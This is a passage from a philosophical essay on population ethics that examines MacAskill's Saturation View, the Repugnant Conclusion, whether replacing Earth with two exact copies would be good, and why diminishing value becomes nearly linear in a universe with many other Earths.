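The result is different for copied planets. If the people of one planet have all eight kinds of experience between them, that planet covers every cell, and a universe of exact copies of it approaches 9, just as a universe of different planets would. One of MacAskill's readers made a similar point in a comment on Forethought's replies, saying that many copies of an improved Earth are not obviously worse than a more varied world. In the full theory a planet would cover much less of the space, since MacAskill thinks a realistic grid would need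 at least trillions of trillions of cells. Even so, copies of a planet are less bad on his view than copies of a moment, because a planet already contains much of the variety that adds value.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit showed that a few plausible steps lead from a world of excellent lives to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. The argument starts with a billion people at wellbeing 100. The first step raises each of them to 101 and adds 99 billion people at 1. This seems no worse, since the original people are better off and the new people have lives worth living. The second step puts all 100 billion people at 3. This seems better, since the average rises from 2 to 3 and everyone is equal. A hundred billion people at 3 are therefore better than a billion people at 100. With large enough additions, the same steps lead to people whose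 lives contain almost nothing good. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

The total view accepts this conclusion and a worse one, that a world with any number of people in extreme suffering is better than a billion galaxies of blissful lives, as long as it also contains enough lives that are barely good.

MacAskill argues that Parfit's steps seem safe only because they ignore variety. He accepts restricted versions of both steps, in which the existing types of experience must stay the same. These versions allow the addition of 99 billion people, but the levelling cannot continue down to barely good lives, because the excellent types of experience would disappear. In the nine-cell model, barely good experiences add value only to the centre cell, so any number of them is worth less than 1. Eight experiences at wellbeing 10, one of each outer type, are worth 7.99. MacAskill adds that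 Parfit's own example of a repugnant world, where people eat potatoes and listen to Muzak, is also very uniform.

The result depends on low-welfare confinement, which the model builds in by giving barely good experiences only one of its nine cells. One reader of Forethought's replies found this condition contrived, and another pointed out that the Repugnant Conclusion returns if every type of experience can occur at low wellbeing. One of MacAskill's two defences is that "variety" here means variety worth having, so our moral judgements, including our judgement that the conclusion is repugnant, may settle how much of it barely good experiences can provide. This is consistent, but if we draw the space of types to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, avoiding it is little evidence for the view.

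MacAskill's other defence does not have this problem. Some kinds of experience, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, seem impossible in a barely good form, but he sees no reason to think that many kinds exist only in that form. This is plausible for single experiences but not for whole lives. A life with nearly as much agony as ecstasy can be barely good overall and still contain every kind of experience. MacAskill accepts that enough lives like this could be better than a world of excellent lives, and says he does not find this conclusion repugnant. The formula gives such lives an even higher value if their joys are varied and their pains are all alike, because the pain saturates first.

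Even with confinement, the Saturation View guarantees only that some world of excellent lives is better than every world of barely good ones, not that every world of excellent lives is. A reader compared 10²⁰ barely good lives, all distinct, with 10⁷ extremely good ones. If a barely good life is worth 0.001 and an extremely good one 10, the totals are 10¹⁷ and 10⁸. When populations are far from saturation, the view behaves much like the total view, so it would rank the barely good lives higher, provided the space has room for that many different ones. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only for populations large and varied enough to approach the ceiling.

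### Other ways to bend the total

Thomas Hurka (1983) and Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) had already proposed a way to limit the value of numbers. Their variable-value views multiply average wellbeing by a function of population size. Suppose the multiplier is *n*/(*n* + 1 billion), where *n* is the number of people. A billion people with wellbeing 10 score 10 × ½ = 5, while people with wellbeing 0.001 score less than 0.001 however many there are. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without any map of types. But such views still rank Homogeneity above Variety, just as they ranked a thousand planets of design A above the mix.

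Larry Temkin's (2012) capped model limits how much wellbeing, equality and other ideals can each contribute to how good a world is, but doesn't limit population. A civilisation that has nearly reached the limit for wellbeing has good reason to pursue other ideals. But it has a reason to create different kinds of people only if variety is one of those ideals or another ideal requires it.

Vidal and Delahaye's *Universal Ethics*, a proposal from outside population ethics, comes closer to the case of the copied planets. It locates value in organised complexity, measured by logical depth. An object's logical depth is the running time of the shortest program that produces it. A row of zeros and a random string both have little depth, because the shortest program for either finishes almost at once. The first million digits of π have much more, because a short program takes much longer to compute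 them. Living things, symphonies and scientific theories are deep in the same way, because they took long histories to produce.

If the goal is to maximise the depth of the universe as a whole, copies add almost nothing. A program that has computed one book can print it again with very little extra computation, so two identical books in a library are worth about as much as one. This discounts copies far more than the Saturation View does, where the second copy keeps almost all its value. But the value of copies again depends on the rule for combining the parts. Vidal and Delahaye also describe a goal that adds up the depth of each part separately, in which case the second book counts in full. They list other options, such as raising the least complex part or multiplying the parts together, and do not choose between them.

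Logical depth also doesn't measure happiness. Vidal and Delahaye argue that hurting people is bad because it damages their structure, and they treat pleasure and pain as signals that evolved to protect that structure. A world of intricate, long-lasting misery could therefore have as much depth as a world of joy. The Saturation View avoids this problem because, on that view, only good experiences add to a world's value.

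### Who gains from variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley prefers Homogeneity. He argues that moving from Homogeneity to Variety requires making someone's life worse and makes nobody's life better. The person who loses out can be told that the universe is now more varied, but that benefits none of its inhabitants.

In Forethought's replies, MacAskill answers that the claim concerns the pattern of value in the world, not benefits to individuals. People who think that nature, art or knowledge has value beyond what it does for anyone must also accept that a world can be better without being better for anybody. He then returns to the example of one person's life. Someone who chooses many wonderful experiences over endless repeats of the best one makes some moments worse than they could have been, but a complaint on behalf of one of those moments would miss the point, because the life as a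 whole is richer. MacAskill suggests that if the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, we might think of all lives as parts of one life.

The comparison with nature and art shows that Thornley's principle rules out many views besides this one. It also creates a difficulty for MacAskill, who wants to stay close to welfarism, the idea that only the wellbeing of individuals matters. Variety is a less obvious candidate for value than a forest or a painting, which is at least a thing in the world. It is a relation between experiences, and the people who have those experiences may know nothing about it.

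Some critics illustrate this with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one of them has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the other world, both have the meal. Each person is exactly as well off in both worlds, yet the Saturation View ranks the first higher, even though neither person would give up anything to be in it. The critics conclude that the view tacitly relies on an imaginary spectator who is bored by the repetition, when neither person is bored.

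A defender can reply that nobody experiences the sum of everyone's wellbeing either, so the total view also relies on a standpoint that no one occupies. This reply only partly succeeds, because although the total is not an experience, every number in it measures someone's wellbeing, and it changes only when people's wellbeing changes or when people are added or removed. On the Saturation View, the value of the world differs in the sealed rooms case even though the population and everyone's wellbeing are the same. Anyone who thinks all value must be value for someone has good reason to reject the Saturation View. MacAskill accepts that people who do not share his intuition about Variety will probably not be persuaded.

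Another reader worried that if a billion people have fairly similar lives of middling quality, the view might favour giving extra resources to one tycoon, whose kind of life does not exist yet. MacAskill agrees that this can happen. But since wellbeing is not part of an experience's type, making someone richer adds variety only if it changes what the person's life is like. On his view, inequality never makes a world better when variety is held fixed.

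### When suffering saturates

MacAskill thinks the most serious problem for the view is how to treat very bad worlds. One option is to let good experiences saturate while counting bad ones in full. Value would then have an upper limit but no lower one, which would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion and related problems in negative form. Enough experiences that are slightly worse than nothing would outweigh any amount of bliss, and tiny risks of vast suffering would dominate every decision.

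If suffering saturates as well, adding more of a kind that already exists in large amounts barely lowers the world's value. Suppose that in the nine-cell model one kind of torture already puts a million units of negative intensity into each of six cells. Doubling that torture lowers the world's value by about 0.000003. A single experience at wellbeing 0.001, in a centre cell with no other good experience, raises it by about 0.001. On this view, it would therefore be better to double the torture if that were the only way to create that one faintly pleasant experience.

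MacAskill replies that every view with a floor on value has a similar problem once it is combined with the rule of maximising expected value. For example, you might think the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering, and have an option that would create one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is not. On such a view, you should take the option if the existing suffering has brought value close enough to its floor. This shows that other views share the Saturation View's problem, but it does not make the recommendation easier to accept.

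MacAskill's proposal that saturation sets in only at astronomical numbers would make the problem less serious, and so would an astronomically low floor. The proposal also addresses one reader's fear that the suffering of farm animals would count for less because so many of them suffer in similar ways. But if the floor is much further from zero than the ceiling is, no amount of good could make up for some sufficiently large and varied amount of suffering. MacAskill is unsure whether that is a flaw.

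The symmetric version also implies that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one with the same total suffering from a single torture. MacAskill shares that intuition only weakly. In his replies he suggests that a supporter could treat all bad experiences as one type, so that variety would make no difference. Suffering would still saturate, however, so beyond some point adding more of it would still make the world only slightly worse.

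### How much of the universe variety needs

On the Saturation View, the best future has good experiences across as much of the space of types of experience as possible. MacAskill infers that very few possible futures are near-ideal. Even a future of joyful and diverse lives would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human or had human origins, with no alien or artificial kinds of life. He also expects a coordination problem. If everyone looks for the best life for themselves, they may all choose the same few kinds of life, and even people who value variety may need an agreement to produce it.

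Such a future would also need enormous resources. MacAskill suggests that coming close to the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. To illustrate slow saturation, he imagines a form that needs trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to its own ceiling. He also describes a curve that stays almost straight until past the halfway point, so each copy up to then adds nearly as much value as the first.

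The view treats copied moments differently from copied planets. Suppose each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies had a hundred billion inhabited planets with eight billion people on each, and everyone had one experience every second. If every experience were the same, the universe would pass the halfway point for that type, at 10³⁶ copies, in about 17 hours. If every planet were an identical copy of an Earth whose people had a trillion kinds of experience, in equal numbers and different enough not to overlap, each kind would take about two billion years to reach that point. With 10²⁴ kinds spread across the planets, each would take about 2 × 10²¹ years, far longer than any star will burn.

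For the first two billion years, then, a universe of copied Earths would be worth almost as much as one in which every planet was different. During that time, each new galaxy of Earths would add nearly as much value as the last, so a civilisation with this value function would have almost as strong a reason to keep expanding as a total utilitarian would.

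## Earth destroyed and replaced by two exact copies

In the cases so far, a civilisation makes its copies from spare matter. Suppose instead that copying destroys the original. Someone owns a machine that can take the Earth apart instantly and painlessly and, in the same instant, assemble two exact copies of it, each orbiting a star like the Sun. Everyone on each copy has the memories and plans of someone on Earth and continues what that person was doing, and nobody notices the change. Should the owner use the machine?

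Some philosophers doubt that an exact duplicate adds any experience. To make the case for the swap as strong as possible, we can assume that two Earths contain twice as much experience as one.

Replacing the Earth with two exact copies doubles the sum over instances. If the Earth is a planet of design A, worth 10 points, the total rises from 10 to 20. None of the other value functions applied to the thousand planets gives the swap a lower score either. The sum of saturating criteria rises from 9.1 to 16.7, the average score multiplied by the share of designs present stays at 5, and both futures meet a threshold list that requires at least one society like ours. These functions depend only on which kinds of thing a world contains and how many there are of each, and an exact copy is of the same kind as the original. Anyone who objects to the swap therefore needs a criterion about this particular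 planet.

### Who loses by the swap?

An obvious objection is that the machine kills eight billion people, but whether it does depends on what makes someone the same person over time. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. On his view, you would lose nothing worth caring about if a machine scanned your body, destroyed it and rebuilt it on Mars, and having two successors would not be like dying either. Most of what people want from their own survival would therefore continue on both copies of Earth. If a copy is instead a new person with someone else's memories, the machine's owner causes eight billion deaths and brings sixteen billion people into existence. A total utilitarian can accept even that. Nebel (2022) notes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that classical utilitarians believe morality can require ending one worthwhile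 life to create another.

The set-up removes most of the other usual complaints, since nobody feels fear, pain or grief. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) explains that we have reason to preserve valuable things because people become attached to what is part of their lives, and severing those attachments is painful. This explains well why it would be cruel to swap someone's childhood home for a better house, but it gives little reason to leave the Earth alone, because the people on the copies are attached to their copied homes and feel no loss.

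Many people still object after all this, and the Book of Job helps to show why. God lets Satan destroy Job's children and wealth, and later gives him ten new children and twice as many animals. Nebel (2015) says in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that in one important respect Job should not prefer this outcome, because new children do not make up for the loss of the old ones. Job remembers his first children, whereas no parent on the copied Earths remembers losing anyone. But it would be odd to think that wiping Job's memory would have made the replacement all right.

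### Keeping a thing and keeping its value

G. A. Cohen, a socialist political philosopher, gave the best-known defence of this reaction in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011). He argues for a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. He distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular thing it is from valuing it for the amount or type of value it carries. He also describes personal valuing, which rests on a thing's special relation to the person who values it. Someone from another galaxy could value the Earth as a particular thing, but only someone with a tie to it could value it personally.

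Cohen imagines someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. He argues that this person cares only about how much beauty there is and treats the statue as a container for it. But the statue is valuable for its own sake, so using it merely as a means to a high total mistreats it. By the same reasoning, the owner of the machine treats the Earth as a container of 10 points that can be exchanged for two others to get a higher total.

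Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not just their value, but he thinks Cohen's conclusion needs a further premise. He imagines someone who treasures a dress because Princess Diana owned it, then loses it but gains another of her dresses that is equally valuable in the same way. It is not obvious that this person has much to regret, even though neither dress is a mere means. Cohen's principle also seems too broad. Pleasure is good in itself, but someone enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to keep it when a slightly better one is available.

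Nebel proposes limiting the principle to things that are worth caring about for their own sake and that benefit from continuing to exist. People clearly qualify, and Nebel is inclined to include ecosystems, friendships and works of art. Pleasant sensations do not qualify, because we want them for the sake of whoever feels them.

This version also explains why a reason to preserve something need not be a reason to make more of it. Nebel relies on the principle, which many philosophers accept, that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing. A living person's life as a whole is better if it continues, so there is a reason, for her sake, to keep her alive. If a person is never created, there is no one for whom that is worse. Caring about such things for their own sake therefore gives us reasons to keep the ones that exist, but not to make more. The survival of the original is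 then, in effect, a threshold criterion that making copies does not help to meet, however many there are.

Other considerations can still outweigh the criterion. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book in which Cohen's paper appears, describes his bias as non-absolute. Suppose each planet is worth 10 points and the survival of the original is worth an extra 50. Keeping the Earth then scores 60, so the owner should refuse a swap for five copies, be indifferent at six and accept seven. If value grows linearly with the number of copies, enough copies will outweigh any fixed bonus, and a civilisation with 20 billion galaxies could offer a very large number. The owner can refuse every offer only by treating the Earth's survival as a constraint that copies cannot outweigh, or by holding that the value of copies has a ceiling lower than the bonus.

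### Friendship, rights and the survival of humanity

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that valuing something often does not mean trying to produce more of it. Someone who values friendship sees reasons to be loyal to friends, spend time with them and help them. Betraying one friend to make several new ones, or to bring about more friendships among strangers, would not show how much a person valued friendship. Scanlon allows that such a person may also want others to have friends, but loyalty to their own friends comes first.

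If valuing the Earth is like this, two new planets do not make up for betraying the old one. The analogy works best for people who have a relationship with the Earth and its inhabitants. It is less clear what loyalty an alien engineer would owe a planet it had never visited, although Cohen's argument would still apply.

Robert Nozick's argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is about what people may do to one another. He describes a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise the total number of rights violations, weighted by seriousness. It could require punishing an innocent man to stop a mob from killing many others. Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints, which rule out certain actions even when those actions would reduce the total. He argues that each person has only one life, and that there is no larger being who suffers in one place and gains in another, so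 benefits to others do not compensate the person we sacrifice.

If a copy is a new person, the people of Earth are in that position, since the existence of sixteen billion happy strangers does not benefit them. Even a utilitarianism of rights would forbid the swap, because it kills eight billion people and prevents no killings. That view would differ from Nozick's constraint only if destroying the Earth would stop someone else from destroying two inhabited planets. Nozick's constraint is also a threshold criterion, since the owner complies by leaving people alone and gains no credit for creating more of them. But it covers less than Cohen's principle. If everyone on Earth freely agreed to the swap, it would not violate their rights, but Cohen would still see a loss. Unlike Cohen's principle, the constraint on killing also gives no reason to deflect an asteroid. Nozick left open whether such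 constraints hold when keeping them would lead to catastrophe.

Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), defends the idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, contrasts this with the better-known argument that extinction would prevent an enormous number of flourishing lives. Both arguments imply that extinction would be bad, but they differ on whether a larger population would be better. On Frick's argument, once humanity's survival is secure, a second planet full of people adds nothing to that value, except as insurance against disaster.

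Frick's argument might even permit the swap, depending on what humanity is. The paper *‘Humanity’* discusses a case in which each generation starts from scratch, not knowing that earlier ones existed. Frick says the species survives there but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. The swap does roughly the reverse, because the languages, sciences and memories all continue but nobody on the copies had parents in the ordinary way. The machine ends humanity if humanity is a line of descent, but if it is mainly a shared culture, it survives on both copies and is safer than before, since one asteroid can no longer destroy it.

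### Can a value function include the past?

Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Promoting peace means bringing about as much of it as possible, if necessary by fighting a war to end wars, whereas honouring peace means acting peacefully oneself, even if the world ends up with more war. Pettit defines consequentialists as those who hold that the proper response to any value is to promote it, and that honouring a value makes sense only when it helps to promote it.

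Pettit defends consequentialism partly because it is simpler. His opponents usually want to honour some values and promote others, so they need a way to tell which values to honour and which to promote. Honouring a value can also look self-defeating. Suppose an exploding star will destroy the Earth next year, and the only escape is to take the planet apart now and build two copies far away. Someone who refused out of respect for the original would lose it anyway, along with everything the copies could have carried on.

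But a theory that allows only one response to value has to treat pleasant sensations and people alike. Replacing a pleasant sensation with a better one seems fine, but replacing a child with a happier one doesn't, which is some evidence that different kinds of value call for different responses. The exploding star case shows that the reason to keep the original can give way when the original is doomed, but not that the original is replaceable when it is in no danger.

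Consequentialists can also include the Earth's history in the value function. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that they can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting properties such as historical significance as sources of value in their own right. A copied Parthenon would lack the original's history, just as a replica of the *David* does. If each planet is worth 10 points and being the planet where human history took place is worth another 15, the Earth scores 25 and the two copies together score 20. The owner should then leave the Earth alone on purely consequentialist grounds.

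This answer works well for the Earth because there is only one. If there were three planets with long histories, and the only way to save two were to destroy the third, destroying it would be the better choice under the new value function. Nozick's constraint would forbid this if that planet had people on it. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* raises the further difficulty that our reasons to preserve some historic things may be stronger than their value can explain. A consequentialist can respond by assigning more than 15 points, but at some point the number only measures how unwilling people are to part with the thing.

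Cohen's principle favours the Earth over the copies before the swap. Afterwards, the copies are existing things of value, so the principle favours them over a rebuilt Earth. Economists say that such preferences depend on a reference point, and Nebel argues that they can be rational. More simply, a value function can express this apparent reversal because a possible world includes its past. A world in which the Earth continues undisturbed differs from one in which somebody destroys it and later rebuilds it. The function can therefore rank the Earth's continuing above the swap, and the swap above the rebuilding, without contradicting itself.

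### Is it only status quo bias?

A less charitable explanation is that people are biased towards keeping whatever they have. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a newsletter essay, rejects Cohen's principle partly because it turns this known bias into a theory.

The evidence for the bias is good. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own less reliable service, and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

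Bostrom and Ord propose a test for such cases. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad overall, and that decreasing it would be bad too, they should explain why the current level is better than the levels on either side. Few levels of any quantity are, so without an explanation we should suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord apply this test to people who oppose raising human intelligence but would not want to lower it.

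To apply the test to the Earth, we can imagine that there had always been two identical Earths and that a machine could replace both with one new copy. People who reject the original swap would probably reject this one too. They seem to think that one Earth is best when there is one and two are best when there are two, but they can object to both swaps without claiming that any number is best, since each swap destroys every existing Earth. Nebel similarly defends opponents of higher intelligence by suggesting that a change in either direction might damage an existing way of life. He calls this only a partial rescue, because other reasons may outweigh the reason to preserve what exists.

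The test is more revealing if nothing has to be destroyed. If people think it would be bad to lose one of two Earths, and also bad to add a second Earth beside the first, they do need to explain why both changes are bad. Cohen's principle passes this version because it gives a reason against losing a planet but none against adding one.

Bostrom and Ord also recognise limits to their method. It applies to quantities that vary continuously, and being the original Earth is not a matter of degree. They mostly set aside moral constraints on action, and they accept that people may keep a mug they have just received because they have grown fond of it. Nebel does not defend every preference for the status quo. He imagines a genie who could move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, and many people would not see the fact that Britain drives on the left as a reason to refuse.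 Replacing the Earth seems more like replacing Job's children than like changing a traffic rule.

A further test of the objection is to imagine learning that the swap happened last night and that you live on one of the copies. If you would carry on as usual, bias may explain much of your objection to a swap tomorrow. If you would mourn the eight billion people who died, your objection is mainly about killing, and Nozick's constraint captures it better than Cohen's principle does. You would have the attitude Cohen defends only if you also mourned the original forests and cathedrals, despite having perfect replicas of them.

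### When one Earth is enough

If what matters is that one Earth survives, one could argue that a single Earth is good enough and that nobody has to aim for more. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Michael Slote brought the idea into ethics in the 1980s. On a satisficing form of consequentialism, an act with good enough results can be permissible even if another act would have had better results.

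Ben Bradley argued in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) that every version of satisficing consequentialism he could formulate allows people to prevent good things for no reason. For example, "good enough" could be set at 10 points, the value of one Earth, in a world with two Earths. If doctors were about to stop a plague on the second Earth, someone would be allowed to block them and let everyone there die, because the first Earth would still be worth 10. Raising the level to 20 would allow the same thing in a world with three Earths.

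Satisficing differs from a threshold criterion. A satisficer accepts that the second planet makes the world better but still permits its destruction. If a value function's only criterion is "at least one Earth exists", the second planet adds no value, so its loss would not make the world worse, which is no easier to accept than the satisficer's conclusion.

Cohen's principle avoids this problem because it applies to each valuable thing that exists, instead of setting a level for the world as a whole. Once a second Earth exists, we have a reason to preserve it in particular, and so a reason to let the doctors work. The principle can therefore protect a growing number of planets, but it never gives a reason to create one. If a civilisation built a thousand Earths out of curiosity or loneliness, it should not trade any of them away.

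None of this settles what to do with the rest of the affectable universe. The swap forces a choice between the Earth and its copies only because the machine needs the Earth, and a real civilisation would have plenty of other matter. Suppose a civilisation follows the value function that gives 10 points to each planet and 50 more if the original survives. It will keep the Earth and turn everything else it can reach into copies. Cohen's principle would equally allow it to build a thousand different societies or to build nothing.

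Perhaps the other planets are worth preserving too. Nebel holds that we have reason to preserve distant planets and untouched wilderness, even if destroying them would make room for more beautiful ones. If that applies to every barren rock, it is a reason to leave most of the universe as it is, though probably a weak one when the alternative is a planet full of people. If it applies only to places with life or beauty, a civilisation may use the rest as it likes, and the principle does not determine what it should build there.

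## When many other Earths already exist

The affectable universe is probably a small part of everything that exists. If the rest is large enough, it contains many societies like ours, and a few may be exact duplicates of the Earth. Nobody here will ever meet them, but if each further Earth adds less value than the one before, the value of one more depends on how many already exist, including those we can't reach.

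### One experience or two

The case for swapping the Earth for two copies assumed that two identical planets contain twice as much experience as one. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) defends this assumption, which he calls Duplication: if two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, there are two streams of experience. On the rival thesis, Unification, the two brains share a single experience.

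Under Unification, an exact duplicate of the Earth adds no happiness, so even a total utilitarian has no reason to build one except as a backup. But a planet where every experience differs even slightly from ours counts in full, so MacAskill did not base the Saturation View on Unification. Forethought's replies mention a story, "Answer to Job", in which God uses Unification to explain Job's imperfect life. God reasons that two people who feel nothing but bliss would be a single person, so creating Job adds something that another blissful copy would not.

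Bostrom's first argument against Unification is that if copying a brain in agony adds no pain, there is no hedonistic objection to making the copy. Torturing someone would also add no pain if a brain in exactly that state already existed somewhere. Because chance processes have some probability of producing a human brain in any possible state, an infinite universe almost certainly contains every such state, whatever anyone does. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure.

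He also argues that Unification undermines ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 kelvin. Even if that is correct, some observers in an infinite universe mistakenly measure 3.1. We can trust our reading because, if the true temperature is 2.7, observers who see 2.7 vastly outnumber those who see 3.1. But if identical experiences count only once, every possible experience of either reading occurs exactly once whatever the true temperature, so our reading is no longer evidence of what that temperature is.

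Finally, Unification implies that whether your brain produces experience depends on which states other brains have already been in. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no brain has been in before, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that a brain in another galaxy has already been in.

The argument from pain uses what we would like to be true in ethics as grounds for a claim about minds, which is usually a poor way to argue. Bostrom defends it by arguing that both sides agree on all the physical facts, so the question's meaning comes partly from its implications for ethics and evidence. The argument from evidence is harder to reject because it does not depend on anyone's moral views.

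Bostrom found only one defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains exchanging matter piece by piece until each has taken the other's place. Zuboff infers that you were on both sides of the operating table all along. Bostrom replies that the puzzle is about which person is where, and that there are two streams of experience throughout.

Duplication also has odd results. Bostrom imagines a computer running a conscious program. An engineer inserts insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, so that each half runs the program independently. Bostrom concludes that there are now two minds, because each half could carry on alone if the other received different inputs. (He argues that with unreliable components, the number of experiences can be a fraction.) If splitting a computer creates a second mind, a total utilitarian could double the bliss in a group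 of blissful computers by splitting their hardware in this way.

Duplication also does not settle how much each experience is worth. Suppose the operator of a simulation with a hundred identical people can either delete ninety-nine of them or run a lottery with a 1% chance that all hundred survive and a 99% chance that none does. The expected number of survivors is one either way, but many people would prefer the first option. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks whether such preferences come from a partial belief in Unification or from a separate ethical view that two identical streams are not worth twice as much as one. Either could explain the preference, but Bostrom's argument from evidence counts only against Unification. Someone can accept that every duplicate has its own experiences and still think that each additional duplicate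 adds less value.

### Why diminishing value becomes linear

Suppose that having *n* Earths besides our own is worth ln(1 + *n*), where ln is the natural logarithm. If there are no others, the first new Earth adds 0.69 and the first thousand add 6.91, only ten times as much. Now suppose that a trillion Earths, or 10¹², already exist elsewhere. Adding *k* more raises the value by

ln(1 + 10¹² + *k*) − ln(1 + 10¹²) = ln(1 + *k*/(1 + 10¹²)).

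When *x* is very small, ln(1 + *x*) is almost exactly *x*, so the gain is almost exactly *k* divided by a trillion. A thousand new Earths are worth 999.9999995 times as much as one. The same is true of any smooth value function that is still rising, because a short enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

The number of Earths that already exist also affects attitudes to risk. If no other Earths exist, a guaranteed 500 is worth 6.2, and a coin toss between 1,000 and nothing is worth 3.5. If a trillion others exist, the two options are worth practically the same.

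Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses this reasoning to argue that people should value happy lives linearly even if they think the returns diminish. He relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch, though any sufficiently large multiverse would also work. The number of happy people across the branches is gigantic, and nothing we do here changes it much. His claim is about happy lives, so money and other resources could still have diminishing returns.

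Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same argument about views that put a ceiling on the value of the whole universe. They think alien civilisations probably exist in vast numbers, many of them beyond the observable universe, so humanity can change the total value only slightly. On such a view, a good future then requires nearly every galaxy, just as it does on a linear view.

But the Earths that already exist must greatly outnumber the ones we might build. If we put one new Earth in each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, a trillion existing Earths are enough to keep the gain within 1% of the linear estimate. If we instead put a hundred billion in each galaxy, the new Earths outnumber that trillion by two billion to one, and the gain is 21.4, compared with a linear estimate of two billion. So for the largest plans, the argument works only if there are far more Earths elsewhere than we could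 create.

When many other Earths already exist, each new one also adds very little value. This makes no difference to someone who cares only about the number of Earths, since only the ratios between gains affect their choices. But suppose someone also gives one point to the survival of the original Earth. If there are no others, 20 billion copies are worth 23.7 points and easily outweigh the original's survival. If there are already a trillion others, the same copies are worth only 0.02 points, so they hardly matter to this person, even though their value now grows linearly with their number.

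A threshold criterion for the whole universe has a worse problem. If the criterion is "at least one free and happy society exists", a society in a distant galaxy may already meet it, and humanity's survival would then add nothing. For a list of criteria to give us reasons to act, at least some must be about this planet or its people, as Cohen's principle is.

### The average view in a crowded universe

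The average view does not give each further life a diminishing value, yet it too becomes additive in a crowded universe. Let *Z* be a background population with average wellbeing *z*, and suppose we add *m* people whose wellbeing totals *T*. The average then changes by

(*T* − *zm*) / (|*Z*| + *m*),

where |*Z*| is the size of the background. The top line is the value that a critical-level view gives the new people when its critical level is *z*. If *Z* is enormous, the bottom line is nearly the same for every option, so the option with the largest top line also gives the highest average.

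Tarsney and Thomas prove theorems of this kind for a wide range of views. The average view and its relatives converge on a critical-level view, and various egalitarian views converge on prioritarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing after giving extra weight to the worse off. In one example, ten billion people have wellbeing 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or leave them alone and create new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, on the average view it is better to raise the ten billion, however many new people we could create. But if there are also 10¹⁵ beings elsewhere whose wellbeing averages zero, creating a hundred billion new people leaves the average about eight times as high as raising the ten billion would.

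Under this definition of convergence, how large the background must be depends on the options, so no single size is enough for every comparison. If the additive view ranks two options equally, the definition leaves open how the other view ranks them. The theorems cover only views that rank options solely by how many individuals there are at each level of wellbeing, which excludes views that value variety.

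A view that becomes additive does not always favour adding people. If average welfare in the background population is 2, the average view's critical level is also 2, and creating people at 1.5 makes things worse. If the background average is zero, the average view behaves like the total view and comes close to the Repugnant Conclusion, which it seemed to avoid.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that a large background exists even without aliens, because the Earth has billions of mammals and quintillions of insects and other animals at any one time. That is enough for choices about the present human population, but not for choices about galaxies. A quintillion new animals every year for a billion years would total 10²⁷, whereas Tarsney and Thomas cite Bostrom's estimate that a spacefaring civilisation could support at least 10³² human lives. For a plan on that scale, most of the background would have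 to come from other worlds.

### When we might be alone, or might not be deciding alone

A person who wants to keep diminishing returns could deny that there are many other Earths, but the evidence is against denying this confidently. Bostrom points out that on the standard Big Bang model, with the simplest shape for space, the universe is infinite unless it is closed, and that the data suggest it is not closed.

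However, even a small doubt that other Earths exist may be enough to bring back diminishing returns. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that no other Earths exist, and otherwise there are a trillion. The first new Earth has an expected value of about 0.69 millionths from the unlikely case and one trillionth from the likely one. Nearly all the expected value comes from the unlikely case, so a thousand new Earths are again worth only about ten times as much as one. With this value function, returns are close to linear only if the chance of being alone is much less than one in a trillion. The drawback is that nearly every decision about the galaxies then depends on a one-in-a-million possibility, and many people adopt bounded or diminishing value to keep remote possibilities from having that much influence.

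Exact duplicates raise another difficulty, because the people on them think exactly as we do. One reply to Hubinger was that when we decide for ourselves, we may in effect be deciding for everyone similar enough to make the same choice for the same reasons. Suppose all trillion Earths are duplicates of ours and each builds *k* more. The total rises from a trillion to (1 + *k*) trillion. This adds about ln(1 + *k*) in value, the same as *k* more Earths would add if ours were the only one, so returns diminish just as quickly as they would in that case.

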